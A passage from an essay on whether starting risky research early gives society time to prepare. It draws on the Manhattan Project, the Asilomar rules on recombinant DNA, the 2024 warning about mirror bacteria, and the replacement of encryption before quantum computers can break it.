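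*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) finds that the project went from little more than theory in late 1942 to its peak staff in 22 months. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts its cost to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. About 80 percent of that went to plants that produced fissile material, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The managers built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium, before they knew which method was best. They also built heavy water plants in case the reactor design failed. Trying the methods one at a time would have cost less but taken longer.

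The project's scarcest input was fissile material, and it created its own supply, although step 5 ties the pace to enabling technologies. An effort can overcome a poor starting position if money can buy what it lacks and someone is frightened enough to pay. Both conditions matter. Germany was also at war and its physicists were not far behind in theory, but Wellerstein points out that its programme never came near industrial production.

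The project also kept up its pace after the original reason for hurrying had gone. Makhijani writes that by late 1944 it was entirely apparent that Germany was not an atomic threat. According to monthly figures from the official history, which Stan Norris posted in reply to Wellerstein's article on staff, the project spent $69 million in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered. It spent less in every other month that year. The war with Japan was still going on, but the scientists had not been racing against a Japanese bomb.

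With the atomic bomb, an early start set off a race, which left society less time to prepare. Weart calls it an extraordinary coincidence that such a dangerous secret appeared just as history's greatest war began. If physicists had discovered fission ten years later, governments might have developed it at a peacetime pace and left more time to discuss it, although rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union could also have hurried them. Races can happen without a war, as competition among AI companies shows, but this war makes the bomb an extreme example.

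### Half a million workers and no public debate

Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, worked on the project up to August 1945. Even an effort this large was not enough to make society take the technology seriously. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* notes that the vast majority of the workers did not know what the work was for. One man who asked at his job interview was told only that it was secret.

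The project's managers compartmentalized information, hid the money in "black" budgets and told Congress as little as possible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). A U.S. Army history adds that strategic planners never considered the possibility of atomic weapons in their deliberations. Harry Truman learned the full scope of the project only in April 1945, after Roosevelt's death made him president.

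Secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build a bomb of its own. *The Manhattan Project*, an official short history, says that the Soviets had known of the work since 1942. That was about three years before Harry Truman, who would decide whether to use the bomb, learned of it. The secrecy did keep the news from most of the people who could have prepared.

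A defender of the early-start argument can fairly answer that Drexler had an open project in mind. An open project of this size would surely have started a debate. But governments hide weapons programmes from their rivals, most carefully when the weapon is powerful and the rival is close behind. So the more dangerous the technology, the less the defender can count on the project being open.

### Bohr, Bush and Conant

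Preparation then fell to the few officials who knew about the bomb, and for most of the war they cared chiefly about whether it would work. The Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control* records that Roosevelt and Bush discussed "after-war control" at some length in October 1941, and that nothing followed.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and then learned from the British about the project, which was already far advanced. The *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950) reprints parts of the memoranda he wrote for the American and British governments. On 3 July 1944 he warned that any temporary advantage from the bomb might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security" unless states agreed in time on how to control it. He wanted the wartime allies to consult early, while they still had a common enemy. In a second memorandum,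 in March 1945, he called for every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, to be open to international control, with a standing committee of experts to revise the rules as the science changed.

Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 but persuaded neither. That September, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), the two leaders rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about the bomb in order to reach an agreement on its control. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name.) They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

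A few days later Roosevelt called Bush to the White House. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that the president was disturbed that Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had spoken up for Bohr, knew about the subject at all. The conversation turned to relations with Britain after the war. Bush thought that an exclusive partnership could lead to trouble with the Soviet Union, but he kept quiet because Churchill's scientific adviser was in the room. Bush also largely misunderstood Bohr's ideas. He believed that Bohr wanted Britain and America to control the bomb and keep the peace with it, when Bohr had asked for an arrangement that excluded no nation. Under these secrecy rules, even the people trying to prepare could not easily find out what the others thought.

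Three days later, Bush set out his own fear in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), addressed to the chemist James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee. Bush thought that if Roosevelt and Churchill tried to guard the secret closely, Russia might make an extraordinary effort to catch up, which could lead to a clash in perhaps 20 years. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, shared much of this worry but doubted that anyone could hold the president's attention long enough to explain it.

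On 30 September Bush and Conant gave Stimson a memorandum on the limits of secrecy, the danger of a global arms race and even the coming hydrogen bomb (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). They expected that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. They proposed that all countries exchange their scientific knowledge freely under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. The advice was good and came nearly ten months before the first test, but neither Bush nor Stimson ever passed it on to Roosevelt.

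### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

Official planning sped up only in May 1945, when Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on policy after the war. The committee had about ten weeks before the test. Its advisers disagreed on basic facts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee tentatively followed Byrnes but also favoured agreements with the Soviet Union.

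Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. On 11 June a committee of seven, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, completed a report for Stimson. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) described the committee as a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". The committee wrote that without an effective agreement the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and that other countries might then overcome the American lead in three or four years.

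They therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan. They argued that a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. To control nuclear weapons, they proposed limiting how much uranium ore each nation could have or, if there was more trust, tracking every pound mined. Countries might also have to dilute their fissile material so that it could power an engine but not a bomb.

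If no agreement was possible, Franck and his colleagues wanted to delay the race so that the United States could extend its lead. A later version of the text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *The "Franck Report"* (1945), adds the objection that without an early demonstration, the country might not support further development and would then waste the time it had gained. This objection concerns weapons rather than safety, but like the early-start argument, it treats extra years as worthless unless something moves people to use them.

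Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the Interim Committee met on 21 June and reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb, but recommended telling the Soviets that the weapon existed and that the United States expected to use it. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and said nothing about talks on controlling it. Officials inked out some sentences of the Franck Report before releasing it in 1946.

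### The plans of 1946

Once the public knew about the bomb, preparation came quickly. Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress debated and passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the American programme under civilian control. This fits step 3 well. But it was the bomb's use rather than the research that convinced people, so everyone outside the secret had no time to prepare beforehand.

The main international proposal came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Their plan would have created an international authority to own or control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Nations would have kept only the safer work. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added penalties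 for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted. In 1950 Bohr was still lamenting the failure of the talks. The Soviets had tested their own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which was close to the forecasts of Bush, Conant and the Franck committee and far from Groves's.

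The origins of these ideas give some support to the view that the secret years were still useful. Bush, Conant and Groves sat on Acheson's committee, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was the leading scientist among Lilienthal's consultants. The Chicago scientists had already written about control of ore and diluted fissile material, and a 1945 State Department paper used the scientists' warning that atomic war might end civilisation as an argument for international control. Without the insiders' preparation, the United States would probably have had less to propose in 1946.

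I think this reply is right about the plan but weak on what the plan needed, which was the consent of another great power. Lilienthal's consultants rejected reliance on inspection, which had been central to Bush and Conant's 1944 proposal, and worked out their alternative in about two months. Able people with access to the facts could evidently design a scheme quickly, but getting the other power's consent would take longer, and the insiders could not begin while their governments forbade them to raise the subject with it. Even the American side was unsettled, as Stimson's change of view shows. At Potsdam he had doubted that it was safe to share atomic secrets with a police state, but by September 1945, in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he was urging an approach to the Soviets.

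Openness might not have saved the plan. Stalin had his own programme and little reason to let foreign inspectors into his factories, and he could well have rejected an offer in 1944, as his diplomats did in 1946. Still, the offer Bohr wanted would have revealed less than Roosevelt and Churchill supposed, because Stalin already knew about the bomb.

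## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

The builders of the atomic bomb worked under wartime secrecy, so we can learn little from their case about how society reacts when scientists can speak freely. Two groups of biologists have since warned publicly about their own research. In the 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and became alarmed about the possible consequences. Federal rules followed within about five years, much as the early-start argument predicts. In 2024, another group warned against making mirror bacteria, which nobody had built and no large project was trying to build. If step 4 is right, such a warning should have had little effect.

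### The pause of 1974 and the rules of 1976

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that combines pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacterium escaped and spread, and Berg postponed that part of the work. His group joined DNA from two viruses in 1972. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a simpler method that many laboratories could copy. Biologists who heard about this work at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate the hazards.

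In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off only two kinds of experiment until the risks were clearer, and urged caution over a third. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the postponed work could go ahead with precautions matched to its likely danger, while some experiments should still wait. Ornes (2026) explains in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the attendees feared a germ engineered to have dangerous traits might escape from a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued rules that ranked experiments by risk and tied the ranks to a new scale of laboratory safety levels.

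Research came first, then alarm, then rules, which is the order to expect if the early-start argument is right. But only a few laboratories did the research, and Pollack objected to Berg's experiment before Berg had done it. The researchers and their funder also wrote the first rules before the wider public became involved. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked the city's universities to suspend the riskier experiments and had a board of residents review them. Over the next two years, Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

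### Why the pause held

In 1974 so few people could do these experiments that one journal letter reached nearly all of them, and many knew one another. Szilard's field was also small in 1939 and his plan still failed, but Berg's group made an easier request. The biologists could keep publishing, which Szilard had asked Joliot's team to stop doing, and most of the postponed work was paused for only seven months.

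The leading laboratories also depended on a few public funders. The NIH could make its rules a condition of its grants without a new law, and a university that ignored the rules risked losing its funding. Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore them, but this mattered little at first because Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first company built on the new methods, until April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. If the meeting had taken place five years later, many of the attendees would have owned shares in companies that the rules could affect.

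Early techniques were slow, which helped for the reason given in step 5. The simpler method came in 1973, two years after Berg's plan, and the first drug made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, reached the American market only in 1982, so for several years there was little to lose by waiting. But the biologists called for a pause only once the work was becoming easy. During the slow years they had private doubts and held one conference discussion, and most of the organised preparation took place in the three years after the method arrived.

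The research results were also public, and reporters attended the Asilomar meeting. As far as the scientists knew, no government was running a secret project that would have made their agreement pointless.

### What the meeting left out

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory accidents. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly setting up a large biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. Agreement among researchers who publish their work did nothing to reduce the danger from that programme, which was arguably greater than the danger from accidents.

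Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, thinks people remember Asilomar too nostalgically. He told Ornes that it was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, technical matters dominated, and there was little talk of the people the technology would affect. By his account, the participants began to settle on guidelines only after lawyers raised legal liability and laboratory leaks. If so, fear of lawsuits partly explains the guidelines, which admirers of the meeting credit to conscience.

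Further experiments, and reviews by specialists in infectious disease, suggested that the original fear was exaggerated and that the usual laboratory strains were very unlikely to cause epidemics. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval. James Watson, who had signed the letter of 1974, came to regard the whole alarm as a mistake. The rules can also be seen more favorably, as a modest precaution that the NIH loosened when it learned more. Researchers could find out how dangerous recombinant bacteria were by working with them under precautions, but the decisive experiment on mirror bacteria would require making one.

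### The warning of December 2024

Many of the molecules of life could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form. No mirror bacteria exist in nature, and evolution could not produce them from existing life.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, set out the danger. The group of 38, from ten countries, included two Nobel laureates and several people who had seen creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria would probably escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. They would probably also escape many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The group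 could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that safeguards could fail or that someone could remove them, and that no countermeasure could protect more than part of what was at risk.

Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They also said that funders should announce they would not support the attempt, and that governments should consider controlling some of the precursor technologies. They wanted no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They suggested international research on detection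 and defence, none of which would require building a mirror bacterium.

A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the report warns that well-meaning research would probably lead to mirror life by default if nobody raised serious concerns. This is close to the technological completion conjecture, except that the scientists expected the technology to arrive unless people decided against it, which they thought was still possible.

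### Thirty-two years from the first warning

Chemists had raised the danger before 2024. After a team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, other chemists wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes their advice to "the synthesisers of life" to think the matter through before getting started, which almost nobody did. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford and later one of the 38, told Ornes that twenty years ago the argument was almost entirely theoretical.

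In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody thought this was cool", recalls John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute. The foundation then gave researchers a grant to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Ireland puts the grant at $4 million, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* at $3 million. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

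Glass points out that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Neither the chemists nor the biologists knew how far the other field had advanced, and nobody had seriously examined the old worry about immunity. Starting the research was not enough to make the researchers afraid of it.

People whose job was to look for dangers raised the alarm. Open Philanthropy, which had also looked into nanotechnology, began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks around 2016. In 2019 it started to fund Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work on biosecurity included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman, also hoping for reassurance, asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, but they could not reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group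 invited experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, became convinced that the danger was real. Glass said that he began to feel ill as he realised where twenty years of his own work might lead.

Before publishing, the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, the governments of Britain and Singapore, and funders in several countries. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. Bohr had unsuccessfully urged this kind of early consultation in 1944.

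### What funders, academies and international bodies did

The responses below come mainly from the accounts of Ireland, Ornes, and Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*.

| Body | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety | 2025 | Reviewed the 2024 analysis independently and supported its key findings |
| Signatories at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar | 2025 | Declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
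| US National Academies | September 2025 | Held a two-day workshop, without recommendations |
| UK Research and Innovation, a public funder | October 2025 | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse |
| Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | 2025–26 | Refused to fund research toward mirror organisms |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | By February 2026 | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
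| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | March 2026 | Called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible |

Cuéllar and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that they knew of no researchers pursuing mirror bacteria. The earlier projects had shrunk or ended. Within about a year, the main public attempts to build mirror bacteria had stopped and some likely sources of funding had closed, at least nine years before anyone expected the technology to work.

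None of the responses in the table is a law. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed even a narrow moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life, which he considered a simple request. Many of those involved thought it was too early to act. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, asked in reply what would show that it was no longer too early.

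In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* on a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Four days later, RAND published an introduction for officials, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein (2026) and four colleagues, one of whom had signed the 2024 warning. They describe policy discussions as still emerging and estimate that mirror life could be 10 to 30 years away.

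### The dissenters

Some scientists doubt that there is much to prepare for. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at a gross disadvantage against natural competitors and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat. He later told Ornes that it was "about position 382 on my list" of dangers to humanity. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He opposes a broad moratorium on early research that might produce medicines.

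Other critics point out that some sugars that coat cells, including germs, already occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a record of the September workshop, lists points from individual speakers without endorsing them. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking, and another thought it premature to identify measures to reduce the risk.

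Fady agrees that the claim about immunity needs testing, and thinks laboratories could test it fairly easily with harmless mirror molecules. His centre has drawn up a list of such questions, with grants to answer them. These tests are the best reply to the charge that the alarm is speculative, since they would strengthen or weaken the case without bringing the organism closer to being made. Esvelt thinks the burden of proof lies with the sceptics. He believes nobody has seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could destroy everything, and he would pause the work, perhaps indefinitely.

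Both sides can cite recombinant DNA. The fears of 1974 turned out to be too strong, and the same may be true of the fears about mirror bacteria. But an unnecessary pause does little harm when the lost benefits are small. Adamala and colleagues think that chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means, so the world would give up little by never having mirror bacteria. If the dissenters are right, the preparation will have been unnecessary, but it will still have taken place without a large research effort.

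### Did the preparation wait for a research effort?

The 2019 grant was tiny compared with the task. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to study the risks, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost of making mirror life at $500 million to $1 billion. Even $4 million is less than 1 percent of that. A defender of the early-start argument could still call the grant the start of a serious research effort, because it had an explicit goal and public money, and some of its recipients later signed the warning. But if so small a sum counts as a serious effort, then step 4 is no longer a claim about large, funded attempts, and the argument does not support launching one.

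The grant also seems to have contributed little to the alarm about mirror bacteria. Esvelt reached his conclusions by reading about immunology and ecology. The grant mattered mainly because Adamala was more persuasive in opposing the project for having once wanted to carry it out.

If the National Science Foundation had instead begun a very large programme in 2019, the alarm would at best have come that year rather than in 2024. The programme would have given society more time to prepare only if it brought mirror bacteria forward by less than five years. Cuéllar and colleagues think that mirror bacteria are more than ten years away and that a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the wait, though they do not say by how much. Even an alarm in 2019 would have been doubtful, because the enthusiasts of that year included no one who was likely to see the problem. A large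 programme would also have hired many more people with a reason not to see it. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own lines of research, as Drexler thought nanotechnologists did.

Mirror bacteria are therefore strong evidence against the word "only" in step 3. While no large effort was under way, preparation began and changed what funders were willing to pay for. A few philanthropists had directly funded the search for danger. Cryptographers have also prepared for quantum computers years before one could break their codes.

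### The debt to neighbouring research

The best defence of the argument is that research did have to come first, and that the 2024 warning succeeded because decades of research had made the prospect of mirror bacteria believable. At the time of the first warning, in 1992, chemists could make one mirror-image protein, and biologists ignored the danger. By 2024 chemists could make much larger mirror molecules, other scientists were making rapid progress toward building simple cells from non-living parts, and people listened. Adamala and colleagues write that advances in key technologies had increased the need for a thorough analysis.

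That is probably true, but the neighbouring research had its own purposes, such as longer-lasting drugs and a better understanding of how cells work, and would have gone ahead if nobody had ever thought of mirror bacteria. It made the danger visible without anyone setting out to create it. This fits Drexler's 1986 view, that approaching breakthroughs attract attention, better than his 1990 one, and it means a deliberate early start would add little warning.

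Neighbouring research also has a drawback that the defence leaves out. The advances that made the warning credible also brought mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. Scientists in 1992 had more time than those in 2024, and used none of it. Between those dates the obstacle was largely a lack of attention, and a funder could have paid an immunologist to ask the question in 1995. Glass and Relman both describe experts who had never considered it, and whose views changed when somebody asked.

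### Experts and everyone else

Step 3 refers to large parts of society, which means many more people than the 38 scientists or the hundreds whom Cuéllar and colleagues count as supporters of better governance after the meetings of 2025. In 2026 the foundation GESDA, which brings scientists and diplomats together in Geneva, held a session on mirror biology for 38 participants from business, government, science and civil society. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the programme's director opened the session by asking whether mirror biology was "the next existential threat for humanity you have never heard of". Smith told 80,000 Hours that a newcomer could probably become their country's expert on mirror-life policy within a few weeks or months, which indicates that the field does not yet have the attention of society at large.

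The mirror bacteria case shows that useful preparation can begin without the general public when a small number of people control what the technology needs, in this case mainly grant money and rare skills. Much the same was true of recombinant DNA in 1974. In both cases, expert concern was enough for a pause and for rules that funders could enforce. But because the public has hardly been involved, the mirror bacteria case does not show that a warning alone can convince the public, so that part of step 4 still stands.

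It may not be enough for laws or agreements between states, and voluntary refusals will not stop a government that wants a weapon. Adam Day of the United Nations University told the GESDA session that technologies often attract serious regulation only once markets depend on them. "The problem isn't anticipation", he said, and blamed the slowness of policy. If he is right, anticipating the risk of mirror bacteria was easier than regulating them will be. Zakaria is more hopeful. She found that officials and scientists at first tended to trust self-regulation, but that many judged the existing rules inadequate after her colleagues took them through scenarios of how mirror life might come about. A few hours of discussion had the effect that step 4 expects only from a research programme, although the participants had already agreed to take part.

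Mainstream public funders paid for the early research on mirror biology, while GESDA associates the more recent campaign to warn of its dangers with philanthropies and networks concerned with threats to human existence. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. These ties do not make the scientists wrong, and the German committee reached its view independently, but some of the apparent spread of concern comes from one circle of people reaching new audiences.

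Funders have given up almost nothing by refusing so far, because hardly anyone expects to profit from a mirror bacterium. It is harder to decide whether to develop a mirror-image ribosome, a version of the cell's protein-making machinery that could make certain drugs more cheaply but would also be an important step toward mirror life. Adamala would draw the line there, and even Ellington told the National Academies' workshop that it might be a red line. Zhu wants to develop it. Fady would prefer that nobody did, but could accept it provided no one ever put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell.

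## Quantum computers, AI and the replacement of encryption

People can roughly estimate how many years of preparation are enough for encryption, because they know which methods they must replace and have some idea how long that takes. Nobody can do this for mirror bacteria or superintelligence. People first prepared encryption for quantum computers, which use the physics of very small things to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary computer far too long. In December 2026 it emerged that AI also threatened some of the encryption in use.

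### What Shor found in 1994

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, private calls, cars and city power grids among the things encryption protects. Older methods work only if both sides already share a secret key, so a shopper visiting a website for the first time can't use them. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, removes this requirement. The website publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. The shopper's browser and the website can then agree on a temporary secret, which a faster method uses to protect the rest of the visit. Related mathematics gives digital signatures, which prove, for instance, that a software update comes from its maker.

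Public-key encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply them in an instant, but recovering them from a product hundreds of digits long is far beyond any ordinary computer using published methods. Anyone who recovered them could work out the private key.

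In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers into primes. His algorithm turns the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four repeat. The remainder halfway through the pattern is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the prime factors of 15. With a larger number, the two neighbours are seldom the factors, but they usually share a factor with it that a computer can find at once. For the numbers used in RSA, the pattern is too long for an ordinary computer to reach its end, but a quantum computer could find its length by making the wrong answers cancel out. Shor solved a second problem in much the same way, and nearly all the public-key encryption then in use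 relied on one of the two being hard to solve.

When Shor showed in 1994 that a capable quantum computer could break widely used encryption, no quantum computer existed. In 2001 a team at IBM used seven qubits, the quantum counterparts of a computer's bits, to run his algorithm on the smallest useful example, factoring 15. Shor's result came decades before any machine could threaten a real key.

### Mosca's inequality

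Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the question of timing to three numbers. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to switch to new encryption, and z the number of years until a machine can break the old kind. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

The first number matters because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until a machine can decrypt them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, adversaries are already doing this.

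Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 8 years to switch to new encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12. A record sent in year 8, just before the switch is complete, should stay secret until year 18, but an eavesdropper who kept a copy can read it from year 12, which is 6 years too early. A record sent in year 2 is just safe, because its 10 years end as the computer arrives, but anything sent with the old encryption between years 2 and 8 is exposed for part of the time it should be secret. To close the gap, the hospital would have to start 6 years earlier or finish in 2 years instead of 8.

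Replacing signatures is mostly less urgent. A forger gains little from faking a signature that nobody relies on any more, so x is close to zero and the switch only has to finish before the quantum computer arrives. This is probably one reason President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set a deadline of 2030 for replacing the methods that protect secrets in the most important federal systems, and 2031 for replacing signatures.

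Under Mosca's inequality, the preparation window must be x + y, the number of years data must stay secret plus the number needed to replace the encryption. The early-start argument has no such figure for superintelligence, because nobody has a finished remedy and so nobody can estimate how long it would take to install. Replacing encryption also doesn't bring quantum computers any closer, so starting a year earlier adds a full year to the window. This is the most favourable case for starting early, but it involves starting the preparation early, not the development of quantum computers.

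### Twenty-two years before the call for replacements

In December 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose civilian encryption standards are followed around the world, asked cryptographers to propose replacements.

| Date | Progress toward breaking encryption | Progress toward replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Shor's algorithm | No official programme |
| 2001 | Seven qubits factor 15 | Some academic work |
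| 2016 | Companies and governments are funding quantum computers | NIST calls for replacements |
| 2019 | Estimated need: 20 million qubits | NIST is testing candidates |
| 2024 | Experts give a real chance of arrival within ten years | First three standards, and a draft plan for phasing out the old methods |
| 2025 | Estimated need: under 1 million qubits | NIST chooses a further method as a backup |
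| 2026 | AI companies find weaknesses | NIST promises a faster phase-out |
| 2030 | | US and British deadlines for the most important systems |
| 2035 | | Planned end of the old methods |

The delay gives the early-start argument some support. Shor had proved that the machine would be dangerous if anyone built it, but large-scale official preparation began only after Google, IBM and several governments had invested heavily in building one. Progress has also been slow, as step 5 predicts. Governments began funding experiments in the mid-1990s, and more than thirty years later Parekh (2026) writes in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* that the machine "isn't here". Of the technologies considered so far, quantum computing is the best example of an early start that went slowly and left time to prepare.

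But the builders of quantum computers mainly helped people judge when a machine that could break encryption might arrive. Cryptographers already knew from Shor's algorithm which methods would fail, and a machine that could factor 15 didn't add to that knowledge. A few of them began looking for replacements without waiting for better machines, and held the first international conference on the subject in 2006. NIST could have issued its call for replacements that year, a decade earlier than it did. It needed only some cryptographers and a modest budget to do so, not widespread public alarm.

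NIST accepted 69 proposals as complete and invited everyone to attack them. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core. Either might have become a standard if NIST had hurried. This preparation therefore required insight to design the candidates and time to build confidence in them through years of failed attacks.

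### When the machine might arrive, and how far the switch has got

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common version of RSA would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. By 2025 Gidney had reduced this to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week, mainly through better algorithms and error correction. This cut the number of qubits needed about twentyfold and did not depend on building larger machines. The largest general-purpose machines then had roughly a thousand qubits, so engineers still had a very long way to go.

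In 2024, Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 specialists how likely it was that a quantum computer would be able to break RSA within ten years. On average, their answers implied a chance of between about a fifth and a third. They answered before Gidney's second estimate, and would probably give higher figures now. Experts quoted by Matishak and Martin in December 2026 still thought quantum computers were years away from use outside research laboratories.

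NIST's 2024 draft plan would discourage the weaker versions of the old methods after 2030 and forbid all of them after 2035. If an organisation uses the old methods until the end of 2035 and its data must stay secret for ten years, the data is safe only if no quantum computer can break those methods before 2045. If the organisation switches by 2030, that date moves up to 2040. Given the specialists' answers, waiting until 2035 leaves a substantial chance that some data will be exposed.

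Progress in switching is uneven. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, meaning encryption designed to resist quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Web traffic is easier to switch because a few companies make most browsers and run much of the network, and can update them automatically. Equipment with encryption built into its chips is harder, and the NSA warns that some buyers may have to replace it. The replacement of SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures, suggests that eight years is not a pessimistic figure for a whole industry. Cryptographers found a serious theoretical flaw in it in 2005, but the main web browsers stopped accepting it only in 2017.

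### The findings of December 2026

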